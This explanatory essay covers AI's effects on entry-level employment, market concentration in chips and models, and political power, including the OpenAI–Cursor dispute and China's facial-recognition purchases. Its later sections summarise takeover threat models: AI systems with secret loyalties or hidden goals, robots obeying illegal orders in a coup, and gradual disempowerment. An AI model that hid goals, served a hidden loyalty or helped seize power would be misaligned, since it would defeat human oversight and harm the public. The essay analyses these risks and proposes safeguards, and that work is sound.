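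Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer if AI closes off entry-level work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, using the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. It compares those months with earlier summers, because graduates' unemployment is always high at that time of year. It also compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

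Graduates' unemployment did not spike that summer, nor did it rise significantly relative to either group. Fairlie and Wu then counted people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job as unemployed. This broader definition raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase that summer. Across occupations, they found some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

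These findings are compatible with the payroll results. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a café is employed, so Fairlie and Wu's measure does not capture the loss, while the ADP data would show one fewer young programmer. The survey is also too small to give reliable figures for workers of a particular age in a particular occupation.

According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment rose over the previous three years among young people both with and without degrees. The institute infers that AI is probably not the cause, since those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That inference is reasonable but not secure, because AI could raise unemployment in both groups if graduates who cannot find office work take jobs that other young people would have had.

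### The economy as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the entire workforce had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They compared this with equal periods after the arrival of computers and the internet, and with a period from 2016 that had no comparable breakthrough. The magazine Money reported in October 2025 that the change looked similar to the earlier ones and that much of it had begun in 2021, before generative AI. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab told Fortune (2025) that AI was not having a broad impact on younger workers.

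But the mix of occupations doesn't show who is hired within each occupation. It stays the same if firms hire 40-year-old programmers instead of 23-year-old ones. The eventual change could also be large even if the pace of change was ordinary in the first three years, since computers took decades to transform office work.

The ADP data help to show why the total hides so much. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Employment there ended up 21 percentage points behind employment in the other groups. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the missing jobs would amount to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2% of employment in the sample. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily conceal that. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed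 fifth of occupations. (The sample leaves out firms that closed, which makes both figures look better.)

Unemployment is high among young Americans, but the figures do not show that AI is the cause. In October 2025 Fortune reported a youth unemployment rate of 10.5%, the highest since 2016. Employ America points out that recent graduates' position relative to other workers had begun to worsen well before ChatGPT. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed found that unemployment among younger graduates rose as remote jobs spread, and that AI did not explain the rise.

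AI adoption is harder to track. The Census Bureau's series starts in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms used AI, but *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the bureau changed its question in November 2025, so part of any jump after that date may come from the new wording. Surveys of individuals give much higher figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of US workers use AI. But a worker can use a chatbot every day at a firm that hasn't reorganised its work around AI, and displacement depends mainly on that reorganisation.

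*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews several results from other countries, which are just as mixed. Across 110 economies, job advertisements for more exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs has fallen in Sweden. In Germany, the link between exposure and young people's employment is not statistically significant after accounting for remote work and the recession.

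Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. Of those who needed entry-level staff, 63% expected AI to make no difference to entry-level hiring over the next two years, 31.3% expected a decrease and 5.5% an increase. More managers also expected a decrease in hiring of experienced workers (24.9%) than an increase (10.1%). This is evidence against the idea that AI will simply shift demand from junior workers to the people who supervise it.

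In an experiment within the same survey, Rost and Stephany randomly assigned managers to read a description of either routine work, such as maintaining data, or work requiring judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers who read the second description were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new junior. Their willingness seems to depend more on the tasks than on the worker's junior status.

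Firms with falling revenue were the most likely to expect AI to reduce entry-level hiring: 41.9% did, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Struggling firms may have more reason to automate. Their managers may also be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, in which case employer surveys will overstate AI's effect.

### When job loss becomes systemic

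Many people can lose work without the harm being systemic. In the banking example, bank 1's failure became systemic when it brought down banks that had never dealt with it. Displacement could similarly be called systemic if it makes work harder to find or keep for people whose own tasks machines have not taken over.

Unemployment depends on two flows. Let s be the share of employed people who lose their work each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find some. When the unemployment rate u is steady, the two flows are equal, so s × (1 − u) = f × u. Rearranging gives

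u = s / (s + f)

The rates in the table are illustrations. The average search lasts 1/f months.

| Lose work each month (s) | Find work each month (f) | Unemployment (u) | Average search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 25% | 3.8% | 4 months |
| 2% | 25% | 7.4% | 4 months |
| 1% | 15% | 6.3% | 6.7 months |
| 2% | 15% | 11.8% | 6.7 months |
| 0.6% | 15% | 3.8% | 6.7 months |

Doubling the rate of job loss alone adds 3.6 percentage points to unemployment, and slower hiring alone adds 2.4. Together they add 7.9, because more people lose their jobs and each takes longer to find another. Displacement is therefore most dangerous when it hits many occupations at once. Translators replaced by AI could look for other office work, but if AI also replaced clerks and junior analysts in the same year, all three groups would be applying for the jobs that remained.

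The last row resembles the American labour market that economists called "low hire, low-fire", according to Fortune. Fewer people lose their jobs than in the first row, but anyone without one searches for two-thirds longer. The longer search hits graduates especially hard because they start without a job. The unemployment rate is the same in both rows, so a low rate is weak evidence that displacement is harmless.

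Job losses can spread because dismissed workers spend less, which leads shops and restaurants to cut jobs, and some stop repaying their mortgages, which weakens banks. In an ordinary recession, output falls along with wages. Automation can instead keep output up while moving income from workers to the owners of machines, so whether total spending falls depends on what the owners do with the money.

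Past job losses have caused lasting harm. Long-serving workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff often take large pay cuts, and many never catch up, partly because their knowledge of one firm is of little use to the next. After 2000, competition from Chinese imports closed factories in many American towns. Local businesses lost customers, relatively few residents moved away, and employment in some of these towns stayed low for more than a decade. Voters in declining industrial regions, including parts of Europe where robots had replaced factory workers, often turned towards nationalist parties. Immigration and older political loyalties also influenced those votes, so the effect of job losses is hard to isolate.

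AI has so far most likely harmed people at the start of office careers rather than factory workers with decades of service. The closer precedent is therefore people who leave school or university during a recession. Lambert and Schindler cite research showing that such cohorts suffer lasting damage.

The harm could also reach firms that never replaced workers with AI. A company that trains a junior bears the cost, but other employers benefit when the worker moves on, so companies already hire fewer beginners than would be best for the economy. If AI makes beginners less useful in the short run, each company has more reason to leave the training to others. The resulting shortage of experienced staff would appear only years later, when the people not hired as juniors now would have been ready to supervise AI systems.

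## Concentration of economic power

If machines replace workers, more of national income goes to the machines' owners. The harm depends partly on how few owners there are and how much control they have over everyone else. People use "concentration" to mean at least four different conditions, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of another.

OpenAI once had a large market share but little power to charge well above its costs without losing most of its customers. At the end of 2023, its GPT-4 models powered 69% of the generative AI market, including Microsoft's products, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Yet the cost of producing a given amount of text with OpenAI's models fell 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs.

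A company controls an essential input when others cannot do without something it sells. Even a small company that earns little can have this control. For example, the only maker of a valve that every power station needs could shut them all down.

Unequal ownership of capital concerns people rather than companies, and it can get worse even in a perfectly competitive market. Suppose the richest tenth of a population owns 80% of all capital and earns 25% of all wages. If workers receive 80% of national income, the richest tenth gets 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 80% = 36% of it. If automation cuts labour's share to 50%, the richest tenth gets 52.5%, even though no company has gained power over prices. Uuk and colleagues also separate the two problems, listing wealth inequality under "Economy" and the concentration of military, economic or political power under "Power".

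### Measuring market concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures how few firms share a market. It adds up the squares of their percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index rises to 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In this example, the merger reduces that number from 3.3 to 2.9.

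The result depends heavily on how one defines a firm and a market. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39% of generative AI spending and Microsoft's for 30%, and both companies' products ran on GPT-4. The two add 2,421 points to the index if counted as separate sellers and 4,761 if counted as one. Someone choosing a chatbot could pick between the two sellers, but a flaw in GPT-4 could have affected the customers of both.

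Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI. That share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 9,604. But the estimate excludes the chips Google designs to train its own models, because they are not GPUs.

The index also misses investments between companies. Nvidia had invested in both OpenAI and its French competitor Mistral, and the index would treat all three as unrelated. It doesn't show how secure a leader is either. A market where a different firm has 40% of sales every year gets the same score as one where the same firm has held 40% for decades.

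### Why AI could favour a few companies

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If F is the training cost, q the number of customers and c the cost of serving each one, then

average cost = F / q + c

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. A company with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $120 to recover its costs within a year, while one with 200 million has to charge only $25. General-purpose models strengthen this advantage of scale because a company can spread one training bill over programming, health advice, holiday planning and many other uses.

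Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on computation for training the most advanced systems roughly tripled each year over about 15 years. If the whole market's profits, before training costs, grow more slowly, the market can support fewer and fewer companies. In the illustration below, training costs triple each year while these profits double.

| Year | Training cost per company | Market profits before training | Companies that can cover their costs |
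| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1 billion | $12 billion | 12 |
| 1 | $3 billion | $24 billion | 8 |
| 2 | $9 billion | $48 billion | 5 |
| 3 | $27 billion | $96 billion | 3 |

If profits tripled too, the market could still support 12 companies. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether profits or training costs will grow faster. The table also overstates how many companies the market can support, because it assumes that competition doesn't reduce profits. If customers see the models as interchangeable, rivals will undercut each other until the price is close to the running cost, and nobody will recover the cost of training. Companies can survive this for a while on investors' money, as many digital platforms did in the 2000s, until most gave up and the few survivors could raise prices.

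AI has weaker network effects than those platforms. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Users' data help companies improve their models but are not the main source of better quality. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that such data can even help a company that is behind if each extra batch adds less than the last.

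The use of AI in AI research might favour the leader more strongly. A company with a better model than its competitors can use it to write code and build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could let the leader keep pulling further ahead, if progress does not become harder too quickly.

Chips and skilled people are also scarce, and having one helps a company get the other, since researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for their work. The market-research firm IDC (2026) describes GPU capacity as the main limit on who can develop frontier models.

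Cloud companies own much of this capacity, and some of them also build models. This integration can make AI cheaper. If a chipmaker and a model company each add 50% to their costs, a chip that costs $100 to make adds $225 to the customer's bill. A single company that made both and added 50% once would charge $150. But a cloud company that builds models can refuse capacity to a competing developer or offer it on worse terms. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider to OpenAI while developing competing models.

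Large technology companies also invest in their customers. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon in Anthropic, which gave the investors influence without a merger that regulators could block. In a funding round in October 2024, OpenAI insisted that its investors not back its competitors. Acquisitions can also be hard to recognise. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

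### Chips, data centres and models

Concentration is easiest to see in chips. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and that $89 billion of it came from data centres. These figures alone do not prove that Nvidia can overcharge, because revenue can also grow when demand does. Its largest customers have some protection, since Google uses its own chips and Amazon and Microsoft have been designing theirs, but small developers have no such alternative.

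The cost of building data centres keeps most companies out of the market. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. But these four companies compete with each other, and others have entered the market. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Elon Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI, now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google while competing with both, and it used the same capacity to train its own model, Grok 4.5.

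Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, need the same chips. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up, agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month ($1.8 billion a year) for computing power through 2029. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

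The case for concentration is much weaker for the models themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model since had led for a third as long. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, puts the median time in the lead at about seven weeks.

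These figures track individual models, so a company that replaced its own leading model would probably count as a change. They also measure capability rather than sales, and people often keep using a familiar product after a better one appears. By November 2024, 16 companies had models that placed above the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on user votes, yet OpenAI still led clearly in users and revenue.

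Open-weight models put more direct pressure on prices, because a customer who finds a closed model too expensive can run an open one instead. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card lagged the leaders by a year or less. A company therefore cannot keep its prices high for long unless it keeps improving its model.

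The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A model from half a year ago may be good enough for most office work, but a bank defending itself against attackers who have the latest model may need the latest model too.

Customers also cannot assume that developers will keep releasing their models openly. Meta released its Llama models partly because it was behind its competitors and had no better way to attract users, and partly because it earned its money from advertising. A developer that catches up, or needs revenue from its models, has less reason to give them away. Running an open model takes computing power, so businesses that use one may depend on a cloud company instead of a model developer.

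AI companies compete with each other, but development remains uneven across countries. Every model to lead Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

The most pessimistic forecasts also depend on competitors being slow to catch up. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy, including energy and logistics. Unlike factories, AI companies can sell everywhere at once without shipping goods, and their products could replace mental work in almost every industry. Carvalho expects such companies to gain political power too. However, this path to concentration depends, according to Carvalho, on how easily and cheaply competitors can match the leading models. A lag of a few months suggests that they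 can do so quickly, though not cheaply. If AI speeds up AI research enough, the same lag could become a much larger advantage.

### The dispute over Cursor

A supplier may also cut off businesses that build applications on its models. In August 2026, SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, a code editor in which programmers use AI models from several companies. On 28 August, OpenAI said that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken such terms before. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change in Cursor's ownership.

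OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw, because it sells Codex, a competing programming tool. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", tbreak reported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's rules on switching cloud providers offered little help because they protect customers who leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier drops them.

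OpenAI did not cut off access. It granted an extension on the day of the deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, in return for stronger protections on how people use the models and their output.

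OpenAI did not explain why it changed course. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to make OpenAI a large customer of its data centres. Anthropic already is one, and reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month.

The dispute shows that a model developer can threaten to cut off a major customer with 11 weeks' notice, but not that OpenAI's models were essential to Cursor. Cursor's users could still choose models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, or connect to OpenAI through their own accounts. According to Inzonex, Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of its traffic, though he had an interest in making the loss look small. Cursor also had a very rich owner with something to offer in return. A start-up that had built its product around one model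 would have been in a much weaker position.

### When many firms use the same model

Even a reliable supplier that charges fair prices can create a systemic risk if too many firms depend on it, because those firms then make mistakes at the same time.

Suppose two firms are hiring from a pool with one outstanding candidate, and each is equally likely to choose first. Each firm's interviewers recognise the candidate 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the other firm's. A screening program recognises the candidate 85% of the time, but if it misses the candidate for one firm, it also misses them for the other. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the candidate.

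| | Other firm uses interviewers | Other firm uses the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses interviewers | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the program | 55.3% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the program, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 45.5% if both keep their interviewers. The two sets of interviewers judge the candidate independently and each misses 30% of the time, so at least one firm succeeds 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of the time. Two copies of the program make the same choice, so that figure falls to 85%. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have studied this problem, which they call algorithmic monoculture.

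The result depends on how accurate the program and the interviewers are. A program that succeeded 95% of the time would do better than both sets of interviewers together. People can also make the same mistakes, for instance if interviewers at both firms are prejudiced against the candidate's accent. Firms that use the same model can give it different instructions and information, which makes identical errors less likely.

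Sharing a model can be dangerous even when it does not raise the average number of failures. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a separate model with a 1% chance of failing on any day. On average, one hospital has a failure each day, and the others can take its patients. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one failure a day, but the failures all happen on the same day, when no hospital can take another's patients.

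Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk only if the suppliers do not depend on the same thing. Two models trained on similar text may get the same question wrong. A business that keeps a Google model as a backup for Claude could also lose both to a fault at one data centre, because both might run partly on computers rented from SpaceXAI.

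## Concentration of political power

Political power could become dangerously concentrated even in an economy full of competing firms. A company that dominates its market can raise prices or refuse to sell, but a government can also tax people, imprison them and send them to war. The main argument that AI could concentrate political power starts from the tasks for which rulers depend on other people.

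### Why rulers need people

The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers need many people to work, pay taxes, run government offices and fight.
2. This need restrains rulers, because people can strike, resign or refuse orders.
3. AI could eventually do these people's work, and might obey whoever controls it.
4. Without that need, the other restraints on rulers, such as elections and constitutions, would give way.

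If all four hold, a government with advanced AI could ignore most of its population.

Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups might use AI to seize power.

Some historical evidence suggests that this need restrains rulers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that governments became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) takes an older example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Once smiths could make iron weapons, rulers could arm much of the population. Power then spread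 more widely and economic inequality fell.

Slaves and serfs got little protection from being needed by their masters. People restrain a ruler only if the ruler needs them and they can refuse to cooperate without severe harm to themselves. AI could therefore weaken this restraint either by replacing people or by making refusal harder.

A made-up example shows how the restraint could fail. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's work. Giving the public the schools and rights it demands costs 30, which leaves 70. Repression costs nothing directly, but resentful people work less. That halves the taxes on work and leaves 60, so the ruler does better by giving way.

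Now suppose AI companies pay most of the taxes, and only 20 of the 100 comes from people's work. Repression then leaves the ruler with 90, more than giving way would. Repression becomes the better choice once taxes on work fall below 60, so this can happen while people's work still provides more than half of the ruler's income. If repression also carried a 25% chance of losing everything in a revolt, the ruler could expect to keep only 67.5 and would give way again.

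The last of the four steps is the easiest to doubt. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve as soldiers, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. A defender could reply that retirees' votes count only because officials, police and soldiers accept election results. On that view, the danger begins when AI replaces the people who carry out a government's orders, even if most other workers keep their jobs.

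### Oil as a precedent

Some governments already live largely on income that most of their people do not help to produce. In these "rentier states", the money comes mainly from a natural resource, usually oil. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put other governments in the same position, with taxes on AI companies replacing taxes on wages. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and be governed worse.

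Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross has argued that it does, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such general effect. Looking at changes over time guards against blaming oil for autocracy that existed long before drilling began.

Whether a new source of wealth makes a country less democratic may depend partly on how democratic it already was. Drago and Laine cite a finding by Masi and Ricciuti that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

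Even among dictatorships, oil has had very different results. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and their resource income per person was similar between 1995 and 2014, at slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, which corresponds to the 25% chance in the example above.

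Oman's example does little to reassure Drago and Laine, because a ruler who buys off the public can return to repression later, and AI could help the police detect a revolt before it starts.

They also suggest that governments are falling under the curse when their revenue starts to look like that of resource-rich states. By their own figures, this is a poor warning sign. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

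AI could still be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. An oil state also needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, but sufficiently advanced AI and robots could do those jobs too.

In other respects the comparison is weak. An oil field stays where it is, so a government can seize it. AI companies can move their profits to countries with low taxes, as Carvalho points out, so a government that depends on their taxes might have to give in to their demands, and power would be concentrated in the companies instead of the government.

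Oil states also sell to foreigners, who can pay no matter what happens to the local population. AI companies as a group have no outside market, and would lose many of their customers if households everywhere became poor. Drago and Laine reply that the owners of land, energy, computers and factories could trade with each other. That is possible in principle, but most businesses today would have to change what they make.

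### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can already make refusal harder comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and autocratic government strengthen each other. They identified 9,267 instances of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news events, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. They compared these with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

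Local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their areas, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that supplied the technology also innovated more. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes this as a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and demand for it improves the country's AI. Carvalho cites further research by the same team, which found that China exports this technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

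A database built from news reports can miss protests that censors keep out of the news, so part of the measured fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. The technology also did not replace the police. Cameras can identify a protester, but an officer still has to make the arrest and could refuse. The Chinese evidence therefore supports the claim that AI can make protest riskier, but it is little help in judging whether a ruler could do without officials and soldiers.

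### Seizing power with AI

An April 2025 study by Forethought considers what could happen if AI did replace them. It assumes AI systems far more capable than those that existed at the time. These systems would outperform the best human experts in fields such as military strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and would control robots able to replace soldiers. The study describes three resulting dangers.

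A workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader could concentrate political power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys military robots in a hurry because tensions with a rival are rising. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that many human soldiers would have refused.

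AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might have them built to serve his or her own interests while appearing to serve the public. If those systems helped design later ones, the hidden loyalty could spread, eventually to systems the military uses. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but these experiments fall far short of creating military systems with secret loyalties.

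Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They would then have better planning, weapons and propaganda than anyone who might oppose them. This could happen before governments have automated anything, and it is more likely if one developer is far ahead. Epoch AI found that the best closed models led the best open ones by only a few months, which makes exclusive access harder while the lead stays this short.

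Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup, when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Automating a few important units might therefore matter more than the military's overall level of automation.

Forethought proposes countermeasures that could make the risk very low. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person controls enough of it to take over. A leader who was already gaining power might remove some of these protections, so they are most useful if they are in place early, while no leader can be sure of being the one who benefits from a coup.

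### Carvalho's three mechanisms

A small elite could also gain control without planning to. In Carvalho's extreme scenario, companies and politicians bring this about by adapting to AI one step at a time. He identifies three mechanisms that could greatly increase AI's political effects.

The first begins with governments that want economic growth and fear falling behind their rivals. They exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help pay for their projects, and protect them from foreign spies. Gradually the companies and the security services become hard to tell apart. If AI did much of a country's work, its suppliers could threaten to cut off access, which would be equivalent to a national strike. OpenAI's threat to stop supplying Cursor was a small commercial version of this, limited because Cursor could buy from others.

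His second mechanism is the loss of mutual dependence, which he takes further than Drago and Laine do. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays taxes on wages and profits, and uses what is left to buy food and hire staff. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. It would then need neither customers nor employees, and the government would have no sales or wages to tax. However, the robots would need chips, metals and electricity, which few families could produce alone. The government could also tax the land and the factory, as long as it could still enforce the law against their owners.

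Carvalho's third mechanism is that people become less skilled. By 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode had gone from beating half of the entrants in programming contests to beating 85% of them. A school pupil who reads this may decide not to learn to program. If enough others do the same, AlphaCode might beat 95% of the next generation without improving, and firms would have more reason to use it. People with fewer skills would have less bargaining power.

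Carvalho also describes a counterexample. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, human players studied its moves and improved. In 2023 one player beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses. But Go players compete with each other for their own reasons, whereas a pupil who wants a programming job has to compete with AI on price.

### When nobody is in control

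Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger they call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even though no person or AI system sets out to take it. By contrast, after a coup or in the world Carvalho describes, somebody is in charge, whether a president, a general or the owners of AI companies.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that these large systems serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. People also influence them because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. The researchers believe this second influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

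Workers spend their wages, so companies produce what people want. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output. If income goes elsewhere, companies will produce for whoever receives it. People might still live well on dividends or benefits while having less and less influence over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become hard to afford.

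Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, a harmful ideology might flourish without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney became famous online, accounts of it entered the text used to train later models, and some of those models can easily slip into the same character.

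The state would lose its reasons to respond to citizens as AI replaced taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and voters might be unable to understand the laws or the explanations.

The process may be harder to stop for two further reasons. First, where a system already rewards harm, AI could pursue the reward more effectively. For example, a media company that profits from addictive content could use AI to make it more addictive. Second, the economy, culture and the state influence each other, so trouble in one can spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people.

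Policies that protect people's incomes can still weaken their political influence. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future or even to secure their survival, which would be an existential catastrophe.

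Competition could leave nobody in control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Suppose a company's directors insist that a person check every major decision. If a rival skips the check and decides in minutes instead of days, the directors may have to drop theirs or lose their customers. They would still have the authority to restore the check, but competition would keep them from using it. Governments could face the same choice with their armies.

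For this reason, a measure that guards against a coup can make gradual disempowerment worse. Having several equally strong AI companies instead of one lowers the risk that a single executive takes over, but the stronger competition also gives each company more reason to remove people from its decisions. Preventing both outcomes would require several centres of power that can agree on some limits.

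The early steps of the argument are more convincing than the conclusion. Wages do direct production, and governments do listen to people they need. It is much less certain that people would fail to reverse the process over years or decades, while they still had votes, property and legal authority over the machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure on all three systems at once would make resistance harder. No society runs without human labour, so they cannot test this directly, and rentier states are only a partial substitute. They also cite AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, but this is his personal judgement and does not come from a model or data.

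### What could keep power spread out

AI could also help people hold governments to account. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer could use it to challenge a benefit decision or a fine, and a journalist could use it to search thousands of public contracts for signs of corruption. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI "delegates" to represent people's interests in negotiations that are too fast or complex for them to follow.

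AI's effect on courts depends on how developers build the systems that governments use. A judge today relies on officials to carry out a ruling, and a determined president may persuade them not to. Ignoring a judge would become harder if government AI systems treated court orders as binding, but the systems could make courts powerless if they obeyed the president first. In both cases AI removes human discretion, including that of soldiers and officials who would have helped with a coup.

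Lawmakers could also spread the ownership of AI, for example through a public fund like Norway's. This would address much of the worry about income, but it would protect people politically only if they also had some control. Carvalho shows how far ownership and control can diverge. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of these buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion in total with a stake of only about $90 billion, so the public could own the other 70% and still lose every vote. Carvalho wants competition authorities to track who controls companies across the whole economy, as well as market shares. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, which would make it harder for wealthy donors to pick them.

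Even a controlling stake may not last. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

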